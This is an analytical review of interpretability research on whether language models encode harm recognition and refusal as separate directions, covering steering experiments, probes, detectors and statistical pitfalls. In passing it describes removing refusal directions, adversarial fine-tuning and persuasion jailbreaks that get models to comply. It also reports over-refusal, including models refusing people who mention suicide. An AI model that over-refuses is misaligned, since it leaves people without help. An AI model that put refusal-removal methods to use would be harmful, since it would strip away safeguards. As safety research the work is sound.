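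### "I don't know" and "I won't"

Comparisons between kinds of refusal are easier to interpret when the prompts are closely matched. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, the researchers wrote 213 groups of four prompts. The four prompts in a group share a topic and form, such as asking for somebody's phone number. One names a person or thing that doesn't exist, so the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Another names a real but sensitive target. The other two are controls, one for each of these prompts, with the obstacle removed. The researchers kept only groups in which all six of their models refused the first two prompts and answered the controls.

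Subtracting each control from its partner gives a knowledge-refusal direction and a safety-refusal direction. At the layer where they were most alike, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79. Using separate controls helps, but the controls were very similar, so the triangle argument may still apply and unrelated refusals might have a cosine of about 0.5, which is below the observed values.

The paper also reports that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction halfway between the two. This adds no evidence beyond the cosine, because the projection can be calculated from it. For two unit vectors with cosine *c*, the projection of each onto the halfway direction is √((1 + *c*)/2), which is 0.92 when *c* is 0.70 and 0.95 when *c* is 0.79. Even if the two directions were perpendicular, each projection would be 0.71.

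The overlap was asymmetric. A probe trained to distinguish safety refusals from their controls was 81% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component.

The asymmetry may reflect how probes work more than how refusal works. A probe uses whatever best separates its training examples. If invented names are easy to detect, a probe trained on knowledge refusals will rely on them and do poorly on prompts about real people. A misplaced cut-off also lowers accuracy, even when the probe's direction is right.

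In the last few layers, the knowledge and safety refusals moved apart along a direction specific to knowledge refusal. The common direction favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two kinds of refusal separated words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". The researchers call this "commit-then-specify" because the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds.

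This order may be compatible with the sequence account, in which recognising harm comes before refusal, despite the apparent conflict. The asymmetry between the probes was present from early layers, so the model already represented the two kinds of request differently. Perhaps only the wording of the reason appears late, since the last layers prepare the next word.

### Replies that are neither refusals nor answers

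Many replies fit neither "refused" nor "answered". A model may give general information without details, add a warning to a full answer, suggest something else, or ask what the user means.

Researchers disagree about how to count replies that fall between refusing and complying. *RefusalBench* (2026) has five levels, but its headline refusal rate doesn't count replies that redirect the user or answer only in part as refusals. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) counts a redirection as a refusal. Given 40 flat refusals, 30 redirections and 30 full answers, the first rule produces a refusal rate of 40% and the second 70%. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) counts general information without specific guidance as a form of refusal, whereas *ALTSTEER* (2026) has a third category for any mixture of refusing and complying. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) treats a clarifying question about a harmless request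 as ambiguous, and includes it in the total but not in the refusals.

People find partial refusals hard to classify too. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), annotators agreed on only 49% of partial refusals, and automatic classification identified only 42% of them.

Scoring replies only as refusals or non-refusals affects the finding that all refusal directions act as one knob. Joad and colleagues counted refusals with WildGuard, a classifier that sorts replies this way. They tested it on 450 replies that three of them had labelled. On the 401 replies where all three agreed, WildGuard matched them 96% of the time. Over all 450, it matched the majority 89.5% of the time, which implies that it matched the majority on only about a third of the 49 disputed replies. In one disputed reply, the model responded to a question about where to take a friend for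 dinner by asking what food the friend liked, and WildGuard labelled this a refusal.

The same classifier would count "I don't understand", "I have no body" and "that would be wrong" as refusals. Steering interventions can therefore have the same refusal rate but produce quite different behaviour.

Larsen and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by asking about happiness and sadness separately. We can likewise ask two questions about each reply.

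| Reply | Does it decline? | Does it provide what the user asked for? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | Yes | No |
| Plain answer | No | Yes |
| "I can't help with that", followed by the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Clarifying question | No | No |

The last two rows fit poorly on a single scale from refusing to complying. They show that declining and answering aren't strict opposites in a finished reply, but not that a model does both at once internally, because it may switch from one to the other partway through.

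### Responses to people who mention suicide

When somebody tells a chatbot that they are thinking of suicide, they may not be making a request, so "complying" has no clear meaning. Refusing can also harm them by leaving them without support. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied how eight models responded to posts from people expressing suicidal thoughts.

They sorted replies into five categories: unusable text, explicit refusals, replies that only referred the person elsewhere or disclaimed ability, generic replies that didn't engage, and replies that engaged with what the person had written. Separately, they checked each reply for 29 problems, including ignoring the person's distress, giving inaccurate information and affirming harmful beliefs. They also varied the prompts, some of which included labels describing the signs of suicide risk in the post, a response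 protocol they had developed with clinicians, or both.

The table shows results for 1,504 Reddit posts as percentages. "Refused" covers explicit refusals, replies containing only referrals or disclaimers, and generic replies. "Risky" means the reply had at least one of the 29 problems.

| Input | Phi-4-mini refused | Phi-4-mini risky | Llama-3.1-8B refused | Llama-3.1-8B risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
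| Post only | 21.5 | 49.3 | 12.9 | 55.5 |
| With labels | 18.6 | 59.4 | 1.2 | 71.8 |
| With protocol | 10.7 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| With both | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

In Llama, the labels nearly eliminated refusals but made risky replies more common. The protocol reduced both. A refusal rate alone would make the two changes look equally good. The size of the protocol's benefit is less certain, because a language model did the scoring and some of the protocol's instructions closely resemble the checklist's scoring criteria.

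Goel and colleagues then computed a direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, none of which were about suicide or self-harm. This direction predicted which posts Phi-4-mini and Llama would refuse, and removing it sharply reduced explicit refusals. So a model can refuse a person in distress through some of the same mechanisms it uses to refuse a dangerous request.

Removing the direction raised the share of risky replies from Phi-4-mini from 45% to 71% in a sample of Reddit posts that included all those the model had originally refused. The share of replies that named suicide or self-harm fell from 50% to 38% in Phi-4-mini and from 74% to 53% in Llama. We would expect this drop if the direction carried some recognition of danger as well as refusal. But some refusals may also mention the danger, so fewer refusals could lower the share too.

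A further experiment on Phi-4-mini separated refusal from reply quality more clearly. The protocol had lowered activations along the refusal direction. When the researchers kept the protocol but reversed that shift, refusals of the Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, while risky replies rose only from 2.9% to 3.7%. The protocol therefore changed how the model replied through something other than this direction. In Llama, reversing the shift did not bring refusals back, and applying the shift without the protocol worked no better than a random change of the same size.

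## The 2025 experiment that separated harmfulness from refusal

The direction that Goel and colleagues removed may have encoded some recognition of danger as well as refusal, because it came from prompts on which the two nearly always coincide. Zhao and colleagues, a group at Northeastern and Stanford, tried to separate them by collecting prompts on which a model fails and examining its activations at two different tokens. They used models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families and presented the results at NeurIPS 2025.

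### Where the failures cluster

Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused the same harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the request were missing. They inferred that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens, after the model has processed the whole request.

A simpler explanation is that developers train chat models to refuse inside the template, so a prompt without its usual ending is unfamiliar, and the model may treat it as a document to continue. The observation was still a good reason to compare activations before and after the template tokens.

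The group chose the last token of the request and the last token of the template. Only the second comes after the signal that the user has finished.

They then sorted plain requests, with no jailbreaks among them, into the four cells. The cells in which the model behaved well, harmful-refused and harmless-answered, gave them two clusters of activations. For each failure, they measured which cluster it was closer to. One version of their score is

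*s* = cos(*x*, harmful-refused cluster) − cos(*x*, harmless-answered cluster)

where *x* is the activation, and a higher score means that it is closer to the harmful-refused cluster. The two clusters confound harm with refusal, as in earlier work, but the failures don't. A harmful request that the model answered should fall in the first cluster if activations group by harm, and in the second if they group by response.

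| Failure | At the last request token, closer to | At the last template token, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | Harmful-refused | Harmless-answered |
| Harmless, refused | Harmless-answered | Harmful-refused |

At the last request token, the failures group by harm, and at the last template token they group by response.

Vocabulary probably doesn't explain why the activations group by harm. Requests that models refuse by mistake often contain alarming words, so they should have landed among the harmful ones if activations grouped by words. The harmful requests that a model answers may be milder than the rest, but that isn't enough to explain the results, because the same requests still fall on the harmful side at the last request token.

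The group also scored the other template tokens and the tokens just before the template, but the last request token was the only position where both kinds of failure fell on the side of their harm label in all the models.

Zhao and colleagues point out that a single quantity could produce the same table. The model may estimate harm at both tokens and get some of the later estimates wrong. Suppose a harmful request scores +2 for harm at the end of the request but −1 at the last template token. The model answers, and the request lies among the harmless ones there, just as in the experiment. The researchers needed steering to rule out this explanation.

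### Two nearly perpendicular directions with the same effect

Zhao and colleagues computed the harm direction as a difference in means at the last request token and took the refusal direction from the last template token. They report that the cosine between the two was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

Noise is unlikely to explain a value that low. The correction for attenuation implies that, if the two directions were the same, noise could lower their observed cosine to 0.1 only if repeated estimates of each direction also had a cosine of about 0.1 with each other. Joad and colleagues recomputed refusal directions in Gemma from fresh prompts and found a cosine of about 0.97 between estimates. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation between harm and refusal in certain layers across five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model and finds that the change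 accompanying refusal has a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm axis at every layer.

But the Llama 2 directions come from different tokens. A model could store the same harm score along one direction at the end of the request and along another at the end of the template. A low cosine similarity between the directions would then reflect the choice of tokens.

Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. The group counted refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases, much as Arditi and colleagues had. Both the one-axis account and the sequence account predict this result, so the group needed a question that a model would answer differently depending on whether the added direction made it register more harm or made it more inclined to refuse.

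### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues wrote a prompt containing a user's request, such as to make a cake, followed by the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and an instruction to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Models normally reply negatively to harmful requests and positively to harmless ones, but here the correct answer is "Certainly" for a bomb and "No" for a cake.

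The table gives the pattern that Zhao and colleagues report for each direction.

| Request | Change to the activations | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | Add the harm direction | No | Certainly |
| Cake | Add the refusal direction | No | No |
| Bomb | Subtract the harm direction | Certainly | No |
| Bomb | Add the refusal direction | Certainly | No |

The harm direction gives the clearer result. Adding it leads a model to write something like "I cannot" in ordinary conversation but "Certainly" in this test. A vector that only promoted refusal phrases could not do both. Subtracting the direction from the bomb request has the opposite effect, as it should if it tracks harm.

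For the refusal direction, the group emphasises the cake request. The model kept answering "No", which they interpret as a sign that its judgement of harm had not changed. The bomb request makes this hard to accept, because there the same vector changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". Taken at face value, that would mean the refusal direction made a bomb seem harmless, which none of the three accounts predicts. More probably, the vector pushes the model towards "No" regardless of how harmful it judges the request to be. In that case, "No" for the cake request doesn't show that the harm judgement stayed the same, since a strong enough push would produce "No" even if the model now judged the cake request more harmful.

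### Whether "No" counts as a refusal

The group posted a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, where a reader called jamies noticed that "refusal rate" had two meanings. It was the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase in the ordinary steering experiment, but the share of "No" replies in the reply inversion test. A model that answers "No" to a question about harm has not refused to answer. On this reading, the refusal direction had failed to produce refusal in that test, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all.

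The researchers confirmed the two meanings. They said that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the vector does, which is to make a model produce words with a refusing sense when it is added, with the context determining which words. They suspected that models learn to use such words to refuse during fine-tuning, but left open whether a model also has a more general concept of declining to answer. The reader then asked what would happen if the prompt didn't ask for "Certainly" or "No". They replied that the model sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes answers something like "No".

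If the direction mostly promotes negative replies, then "refusal" in the paper's title means something shallower than a decision not to help. But the direction probably does more than promote a list of negative words. In some of the mixed replies, the model declines outright, and a preference for "No" doesn't easily explain why steered models give false reasons for refusing, as in the yoga example. The reply inversion test can't settle the question because it gives the model only two words to choose from.

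The test still shows that the two directions aren't interchangeable. Adding the harm direction moves the answer towards "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction moves it towards "No". Two versions of the same vector would move the answer the same way. The one-axis account could explain this if the refusal vector contained the harm signal plus a push towards negative words, but that push would be a second quantity.

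The claim that the refusal direction leaves the harm judgement alone is less secure. Let *h* be the amount by which a vector raises the judged harm of a request, and *w* the amount by which it favours the word "No" over "Certainly", both in log-odds. In the original test,

change in the log-odds of "Certainly" = *h* − *w*

A vector with *h* = 0 and *w* = 6 lowers these log-odds by 6. So does a vector with *h* = 2 and *w* = 8, although the second one makes the request seem more harmful. Now suppose the prompt asks whether the request is safe, with the same two answers. "No" becomes the answer for a harmful request, and

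change in the log-odds of "No" = *h* + *w*

This is 6 for the first vector and 10 for the second. Averaging the changes in the "harmful" answer over the two versions gives (−6 + 6)/2 = 0 and (−6 + 10)/2 = 2, which are the correct values of *h*. Psychologists remove yes-saying from mood ratings in much the same way.

The harm direction needs this correction less. It normally makes models refuse, so any push towards particular words would probably favour "No", yet the model answered "Certainly".

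### A replication and its control

Reblitz-Richardson (2026) partially replicated the harm half of the test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. Adding the harm direction in two newer models flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B.

These counts had no control at first. Adding any large vector to a model's activations disturbs its processing, and some replies will flip for that reason alone. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes a later check on the Llama model with 100 items and 20 random directions, using random vectors of the same length as the harm vector. The experiment used two doses, with vectors either half as long as the activation or equal to it in length.

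| Vector added to Llama-3.1-8B | Replies flipped, half length | Replies flipped, full length |
|---|---|---|
| Harm direction | 0% | 0% |
| Random directions, 95th percentile | 61% | 83% |

The random vectors flipped so many replies because most had only a small margin between the two answers. Before steering, the margin averaged 1.8 in favour of "safe". The random vectors shrank the margins towards zero, and many of the small ones changed sign. A flip count can therefore rise when steering merely disrupts the model's processing of the request.

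The harm direction moved every margin further towards "safe", by an average of 2.1 at the lower dose and 2.6 at the higher one. This is more damaging to the original claim, because a vector that makes requests seem more harmful should have moved the margins the other way. Reblitz-Richardson therefore describes the specificity control for Llama as failed rather than merely missing.

A smaller dose might have worked better, but the lower dose was not excessive. It was almost the same size as the natural difference between harmful and harmless activations in the reasoning models that Reblitz-Richardson had studied earlier, which was 0.44 to 0.49 of the activation's length.

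Reblitz-Richardson bases the causal claim on the Qwen figure, which never had a random-direction control. The average shift there was 17.4 in the expected direction, against 3.0 in the first Llama run, but random disturbance might also produce a shift that large. Shrinking a margin can move it only as far as zero, so the margins would have to have been at least that wide to begin with, and they may well have been. If the shift refers to the same kind of margin and was similar across items, the two-thirds of replies that didn't flip after a move of about 17 must have had margins wider than that. The 33% flip rate is suggestive, but showing that it has anything to do with harm would require the same control with 20 random directions.

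The two papers also describe the measurement differently. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice* counts flips from one judgement to its opposite, which is the reply inversion test. The methods paper counts flips between compliance and refusal, which would be another refusal rate, with the ambiguity the test was meant to remove. The replication reports flips only for the harm direction, so the contrast between the two directions still depends on the original experiment.

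The geometric findings have replicated better than the steering results. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, activations for harmful and harmless requests were very well separated at the instruction token, at 5.01 standard deviations apart (d′ = 5.01). This measures the model's internal signal, not its refusals. The cosine between this harm signal and the later refusal signal was 0.16, close to the value in Llama 2.

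### A harm detector

If a model's activations at the end of a request mark it as harmful but the model answers anyway, a developer could use those activations as a warning. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard that does this. It checks whether a new request's activations are closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. It needs no second model, because the chat model has already computed the activations.

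The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to flag unsafe content. The test cases included harmful requests that had avoided refusal by the chat models, through persuasion or other means, and harmless requests that the models had refused. Latent Guard generally performed comparably or better. The widest reported gap was on persuasion prompts with Qwen2, where Latent Guard classified 75% correctly and Llama Guard 3 classified 17.8% correctly.

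Qwen2 answered these harmful persuasion prompts, so they belong in the harmful-answered cell. For three-quarters of them, its activations were still on the harmful side. If harmfulness and refusal were a single axis, those activations should have been closer to those of the other prompts it answered. The remaining quarter were on the harmless side, as they would be if the persuasion had lowered the model's estimate of harm. So jailbreaks seem to work sometimes because the model doesn't recognize the harm and sometimes because it complies despite recognizing it, and these cases can't be distinguished from a transcript.

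A more direct comparison supports the same conclusion. The group scored how strongly each jailbreak prompt resembled the harmful cluster at the request and the refused cluster at the template, and called these scores the model's "beliefs" about harm and refusal. The refusal score was low overall, but the harm score stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak.

However, a detector that flagged every long or unusual prompt would also do well on harmful persuasion prompts. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that models had wrongly refused, which partly rules out this explanation. A better control would wrap harmless requests in the same persuasive language. If these also fell in the harmful cluster, the detector would be responding to the persuasion rather than the request.

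*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the general idea further with SIREN, a detector that uses probes to find safety-related neurons in many layers and combines them. SIREN outperformed the leading open guard models with 250 times fewer trainable parameters. This is good evidence that harm is easy to detect from a model's activations, but weaker evidence on whether harm and refusal share one axis, because the probes may also use a refusal signal.

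### Models retrained to comply

Zhao and colleagues also examined models after adversarial fine-tuning, further training that makes a model accept harmful instructions. The models' behaviour changed, but their internal harm signal stayed largely the same, so a detector based on it could still work.

A single axis could also produce this result, which makes it weaker evidence for two. Fine-tuning could leave one harm-and-refusal quantity intact and change only how later layers respond to it. For example, if a model used to refuse requests that scored above 3 and now refuses only those above 10, it will answer a request that scores 5 even though the score hasn't changed. The result does rule out the explanation that the model complies because it has stopped distinguishing harmful from harmless requests.

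Zhao and colleagues report on their project page that fine-tuning also had little effect on the model's "belief" about refusal. This makes "refusal direction" a questionable name. If the activations at the last template token still resemble those of refused requests while the model complies, they can't be a record of the final decision. They may represent an inclination to refuse that the retrained layers override, or the fine-tuning may act on the reply after it has begun. In either case, there would be at least one more step between the refusal direction and the reply.

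### Harm first, refusal second

Zhao and colleagues present harmfulness and refusal as separate dimensions, but their steering results don't fit full independence. Adding the harm direction raised both refusal and the model's judgement of harm. The sequence account, in which judging a request harmful leads to refusal, predicts both effects. If the two were unconnected, only the judgement of harm would have risen. The token positions also fit a sequence, since the harm signal is clearest at the end of the request and the refusal signal appears at the template tokens that follow.

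The group's comparison of risk categories gives some further support. The harm direction varied more from one category to another than the refusal direction did. We would expect this if a model recognised different kinds of harm in different ways but refused them all in much the same way. Joad and colleagues likewise found a close match between the refusal directions for hate speech and for help with crimes.

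The experiment doesn't show the asymmetry that should distinguish the sequence from a single axis, because the push towards "No" hides any effect of the refusal direction on the harm judgement. It also doesn't show that the two signals are connected. The harm direction makes models refuse, but it might do so without going through the refusal signal at the last template token. A researcher could test this by adding the harm direction at the request while holding the refusal signal at its original value. If the model then stopped refusing, the effect of the harm direction on refusal would have to pass through that signal.

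## How the token and the prompts chosen for measurement change the result

Zhao and colleagues took their harm and refusal directions from different tokens, which may partly explain the low cosine between them. Researchers can find out how much the tokens matter by keeping the concept fixed and changing only the measurement. Llorente-Saguer (2026) did this in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, using a simple contrast between harmful and harmless prompts.

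### Twelve small models and a full stop

The experiment covered three models from each of four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3), with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters: a base model, an instruction-tuned chat version, and a copy of the chat version from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. One direction was the difference in means. An optimiser produced another by adjusting the direction until it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones as often as possible.

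The test set contained held-out prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca, along with prompts from three collections not used in the fitting. HarmBench and JailbreakBench supplied harmful requests, and the safe half of XSTest supplied harmless requests with alarming words.

Llorente-Saguer scored each direction in two ways. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The stricter measure, the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, is the share of harmful prompts that score above a cut-off exceeded by only 1% of harmless prompts.

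A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many harmful prompts at the strict cut-off. The optimised directions had an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80% of harmful prompts at that cut-off. The plain differences in means had almost the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught 71%. ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 and caught 30%.

Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation from every prompt before fitting anything, because all the AdvBench prompts ended in a full stop and almost none of the Alpaca prompts did. A classifier that checked only for the full stop would have had an AUROC above 0.99, about as good as the best harm directions in the paper. Without this step, a direction labelled as harm could have tracked the full stop instead.

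### Harm detection after the removal of refusal

If harm recognition and refusal were a single dimension, removing it should make harmful prompts hard to detect. The paper's summary reports an AUROC difference of at most 0.003 between the chat models and their refusal-removed copies, but its detailed results show slightly larger differences. The table lists these for the optimised directions, along with the share of harmful prompts detected at a 1% false positive rate.

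| Family | AUROC, chat model | AUROC, refusal removed | Caught, chat model | Caught, refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 83% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.979 | 0.974 | 79% | 75% |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 86% | 89% |
| Gemma-3 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 77% | 74% |

The biggest difference in AUROC is 0.007 here, and 0.014 for the plain difference in means. These are still small. The fall from 83% to 72% in Qwen2.5 looks more serious, but the 95% interval around the lower figure runs from 46% to 84%. Reblitz-Richardson found something similar in three other models, where a probe for moral content was still perfectly accurate after the removal of the refusal direction. (In one of them, a Llama model, the removal only cut refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 48%, so "refusal-removed" can be an exaggeration.)

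This favours separate representations, though less strongly than it seems. Llorente-Saguer fitted a new direction to each copy, and a new direction can use any difference between the prompts, including their vocabulary. A model still represents the word "bomb" after refusal is removed. Directions fitted on the chat models also worked on the copies, with a loss of at most 0.003, but those directions could depend on vocabulary too.

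The result also depends on where activations are measured. These tests used prompts without a chat template and activations from the request's tokens. When Llorente-Saguer took the refusal direction from the last template token and removed it from such activations, the difference in means kept 99% of its length. The harm signal in these activations hardly contains the refusal direction, so deleting that direction can't directly erase the signal. But the survival of harm detection does show that the models don't need the refusal direction to compute the harm signal.

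### The same contrast, 73 degrees apart

To compare the measurements, Llorente-Saguer put the prompts inside the chat template and calculated the direction from harmless to harmful twice in each of the four chat models. One direction came from activations at the last template token, where Arditi and colleagues had looked for refusal. The other came from max-pooling, which takes the highest value of each vector entry across the tokens of the request.

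At the same layer, the two directions were on average 73 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.3. Neither calculation used information about whether the model refused. If someone had labelled one direction "harm" and the other "refusal", the cosine would have looked like good evidence for two concepts.

This isn't enough to dismiss Zhao and colleagues' cosine of 0.1. Max-pooling combines entries from different tokens into a vector that may not occur at any of them, so some of the 73 degrees could come from the pooling rather than the position. Prompt length can also affect the pooled vector, because a maximum over more tokens tends to be higher. Directions measured at two single tokens might be closer together.

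Harm and refusal nearly coincide on AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, so at the last template token the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts may be mostly a contrast between refusing and answering. In that case, the 73 degrees would again be the separation between harm and refusal. Llorente-Saguer acknowledges that the measurements can't distinguish one feature measured in two places from two separate features.

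Detection rates are ambiguous in the same way. At a 1% false positive rate, the optimised directions detected 69% of harmful prompts when fitted at the last token of a raw prompt and 91% when fitted at the last token of the template. The rate may be higher with the template because it helps a chat model work normally, or because the directions fitted there may detect refusal.

Base models could help show whether token position or refusal explains the angle in chat models. If a base model doesn't tend to refuse, but its directions at two single tokens are still about 73 degrees apart, then position alone is enough to produce the angle. If the directions nearly coincide, refusal becomes the more likely explanation.

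Token position has less effect on whether harm can be detected, at least with plain requests. In a control experiment, *Before the Last Token* (2026) applied one probe to every token of ordinary harmful prompts. The probe's highest score within the request averaged 0.99 to 1.00, compared with 0.92 to 0.98 at the final token. This gap probably overstates the effect of position, because the highest of many scores will usually exceed a single score.

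### Why an angle is not a correlation

The angle between two directions compares two lists of weights. For the question of one axis or two, it matters more whether the two scores rise and fall together across actual prompts. If *a* and *b* are the directions and *S* is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the scores is

*r* = *a*′*Sb* / √((*a*′*Sa*)(*b*′*Sb*))

where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. The diagonal of *S* holds the variance of each entry in the activations, and the other cells hold the covariance of each pair of entries. If all the entries had the same variance and none were correlated, *S* would cancel and *r* would equal the cosine. Real activations are very different from that.

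Take a residual stream with two entries, both of which are noisy copies of a single harm level *h*. Let *h* have a variance of 1 and let each entry add its own independent noise with a variance of 0.05. Then

*S* = [1.05, 1; 1, 1.05]

with the semicolon separating the rows. The direction *a* = (1, 0) picks out the first entry and *b* = (0, 1) the second. They are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. But *a*′*Sb* = 1, and *a*′*Sa* and *b*′*Sb* are both 1.05, so the scores correlate at 1/1.05 = 0.95. A researcher who looked only at the angle would report two unrelated concepts in a model that has one.

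Two directions can also have a high cosine even though their scores are only weakly correlated. Suppose the entries are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 100, and let *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (0.95, 0.31). The cosine is 0.95, but the scores correlate at only 0.29 because the second entry, despite its small weight, contributes most of the variance in the scores along *b*.

Residual streams contain a few entries with very large values. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, attributes unstable cosines to these entries. For one pair of related models, the cosine between their harm directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out. Tsatsos therefore divides each entry by its standard deviation before measuring angles.

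Llorente-Saguer applied the max-pooled direction to activations from the last template token, and the template direction to max-pooled activations. Each direction worked well on the other's activations, with AUROCs from 0.91 to 0.996, even though the two directions are 73 degrees apart. This is possible because directions separated by a large angle can still produce correlated scores.

We can calculate what to expect if activations varied equally in every direction. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, d′ (the separation in standard deviations) determines the AUROC:

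AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.99, typical for a direction on its own activations, corresponds to a d′ of 3.3. A direction 73 degrees away would keep a fraction cos 73° of this, or about 1.0, and its AUROC would be only 0.76. The measured values are far higher, so the activations can't vary equally in all directions. The two directions evidently have much more in common, as detectors, than the angle suggests.

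Tsatsos tested the same formula on four base models and their distilled successors, which DeepSeek had made by training the base models further on text from a stronger reasoning model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts differed by 30 to 35 degrees between each base model and its successor. Assuming equal spread, a probe trained on the base model should keep 82% to 86% of the separation available in the successor. It kept 88% to 98%, and its AUROC changed by at most 0.011.

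Large rotations can make detection worse. In Llorente-Saguer's experiment, Gemma-3's harm direction rotated by 73 degrees between the base and chat versions. The base model's direction still had an AUROC of 0.922 on the chat version, but it detected only 18% of harmful prompts at the strict cut-off, compared with 75% for the chat version's own direction.

In research on truthfulness, the correlation formula has predicted how well probes transfer better than the angle has. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on one kind of true and false statement and tested them on others. The formula, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity, accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. They point out that their activations varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so most of the entries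 in an ordinary cosine add mostly noise.

A high correlation between two scores doesn't establish a single axis either, because it can arise entirely from both scores following the harmful/harmless label. Suppose each score separates harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.99, but the two are independent within each group. If each score has a variance of 1 within each group, then in an even mixture the gap d′ between the group averages adds d′²/4 = 2.7 to each score's variance and to their covariance. The correlation is then 2.7/3.7 = 0.73.

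The remedy is to compute *S* from the harmful prompts alone. If harm recognition and refusal share one axis, prompts with higher harm scores should also have higher refusal scores, with a correlation close to 1 after correcting for noise. If the two can vary independently, the correlation should be much lower. It can't be calculated from published AUROCs, but anyone with the activations could calculate it in minutes.

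### How the prompts change the direction

XSTest's harmless prompts are meant to be hard to distinguish from harmful ones, yet Llorente-Saguer's directions separated them from AdvBench's harmful prompts better than they separated Alpaca's ordinary prompts. The average AUROC was 0.998 with XSTest and 0.992 with Alpaca. One plausible reason is that AdvBench and XSTest also differ in style. AdvBench consists of instructions and XSTest has many short questions, so a direction can separate the two sets without responding to harm.

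Tsatsos removed much of this advantage by using both halves of XSTest, which pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Probes on the base models now had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a classifier that used only short strings of characters from the text. The activations therefore contain information about harm beyond the wording.

That advantage shrank on OR-Bench, another collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming. The same probes had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default cut-off, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. So a "harm direction" partly tracks alarming language, and how much it does so depends on the prompts.

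The choice of prompts can also change which detector performs better. Latent Guard generally did about as well as Llama Guard 3 in Zhao and colleagues' tests. But on Llorente-Saguer's plainer prompts, it caught 58% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate, while Llama Guard 3 caught 93%.

Alarming language can also lower the cosine between harm and refusal. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) withdrew an initial claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. The claim was based on a low cosine of about 0.1, which Kwon then found came from using harmless prompts that sounded alarming and were over-refused.

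A small example shows how this can happen even with all four cells filled. Suppose a model tracks only two things, harm and alarming wording, and refuses when their sum exceeds 3. It has no separate refusal signal. Its prompts have these average activations, with harm first:

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Harmless | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |

The harm contrast is (6, 1) − (0, 4) = (6, −3), and the refusal contrast is (4, 5) − (2, 0) = (2, 5). Their cosine is −0.08. But the direction that determines refusal is (1, 1), whose cosine with the harm axis is 0.71. The over-refused prompts are much more alarming than the others, which tilts the two contrasts in opposite directions. Adding alarming prompts that the model answers would reduce the distortion.

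Zhao and colleagues' grouping of failures is safer evidence than their cosine, because alarming wording probably doesn't explain it.

### Is harm one direction?

So far, "the harm direction" has meant the direction that separates one mixture of harmful prompts from one set of harmless ones. Different kinds of harm could have different directions. If so, the angle between the harm and refusal directions would also depend on which harms a researcher included.

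Maruyama and Pace looked for this in an exploratory study of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released versions saved during training. Using 39 of these versions and seven categories of harmful prompt, they computed a direction for each category relative to a shared set of Alpaca prompts. The directions never merged into one. Violence, financial crime, non-violent crime and drugs stayed fairly close together, while discrimination and hate speech were further away and privacy violations were furthest.

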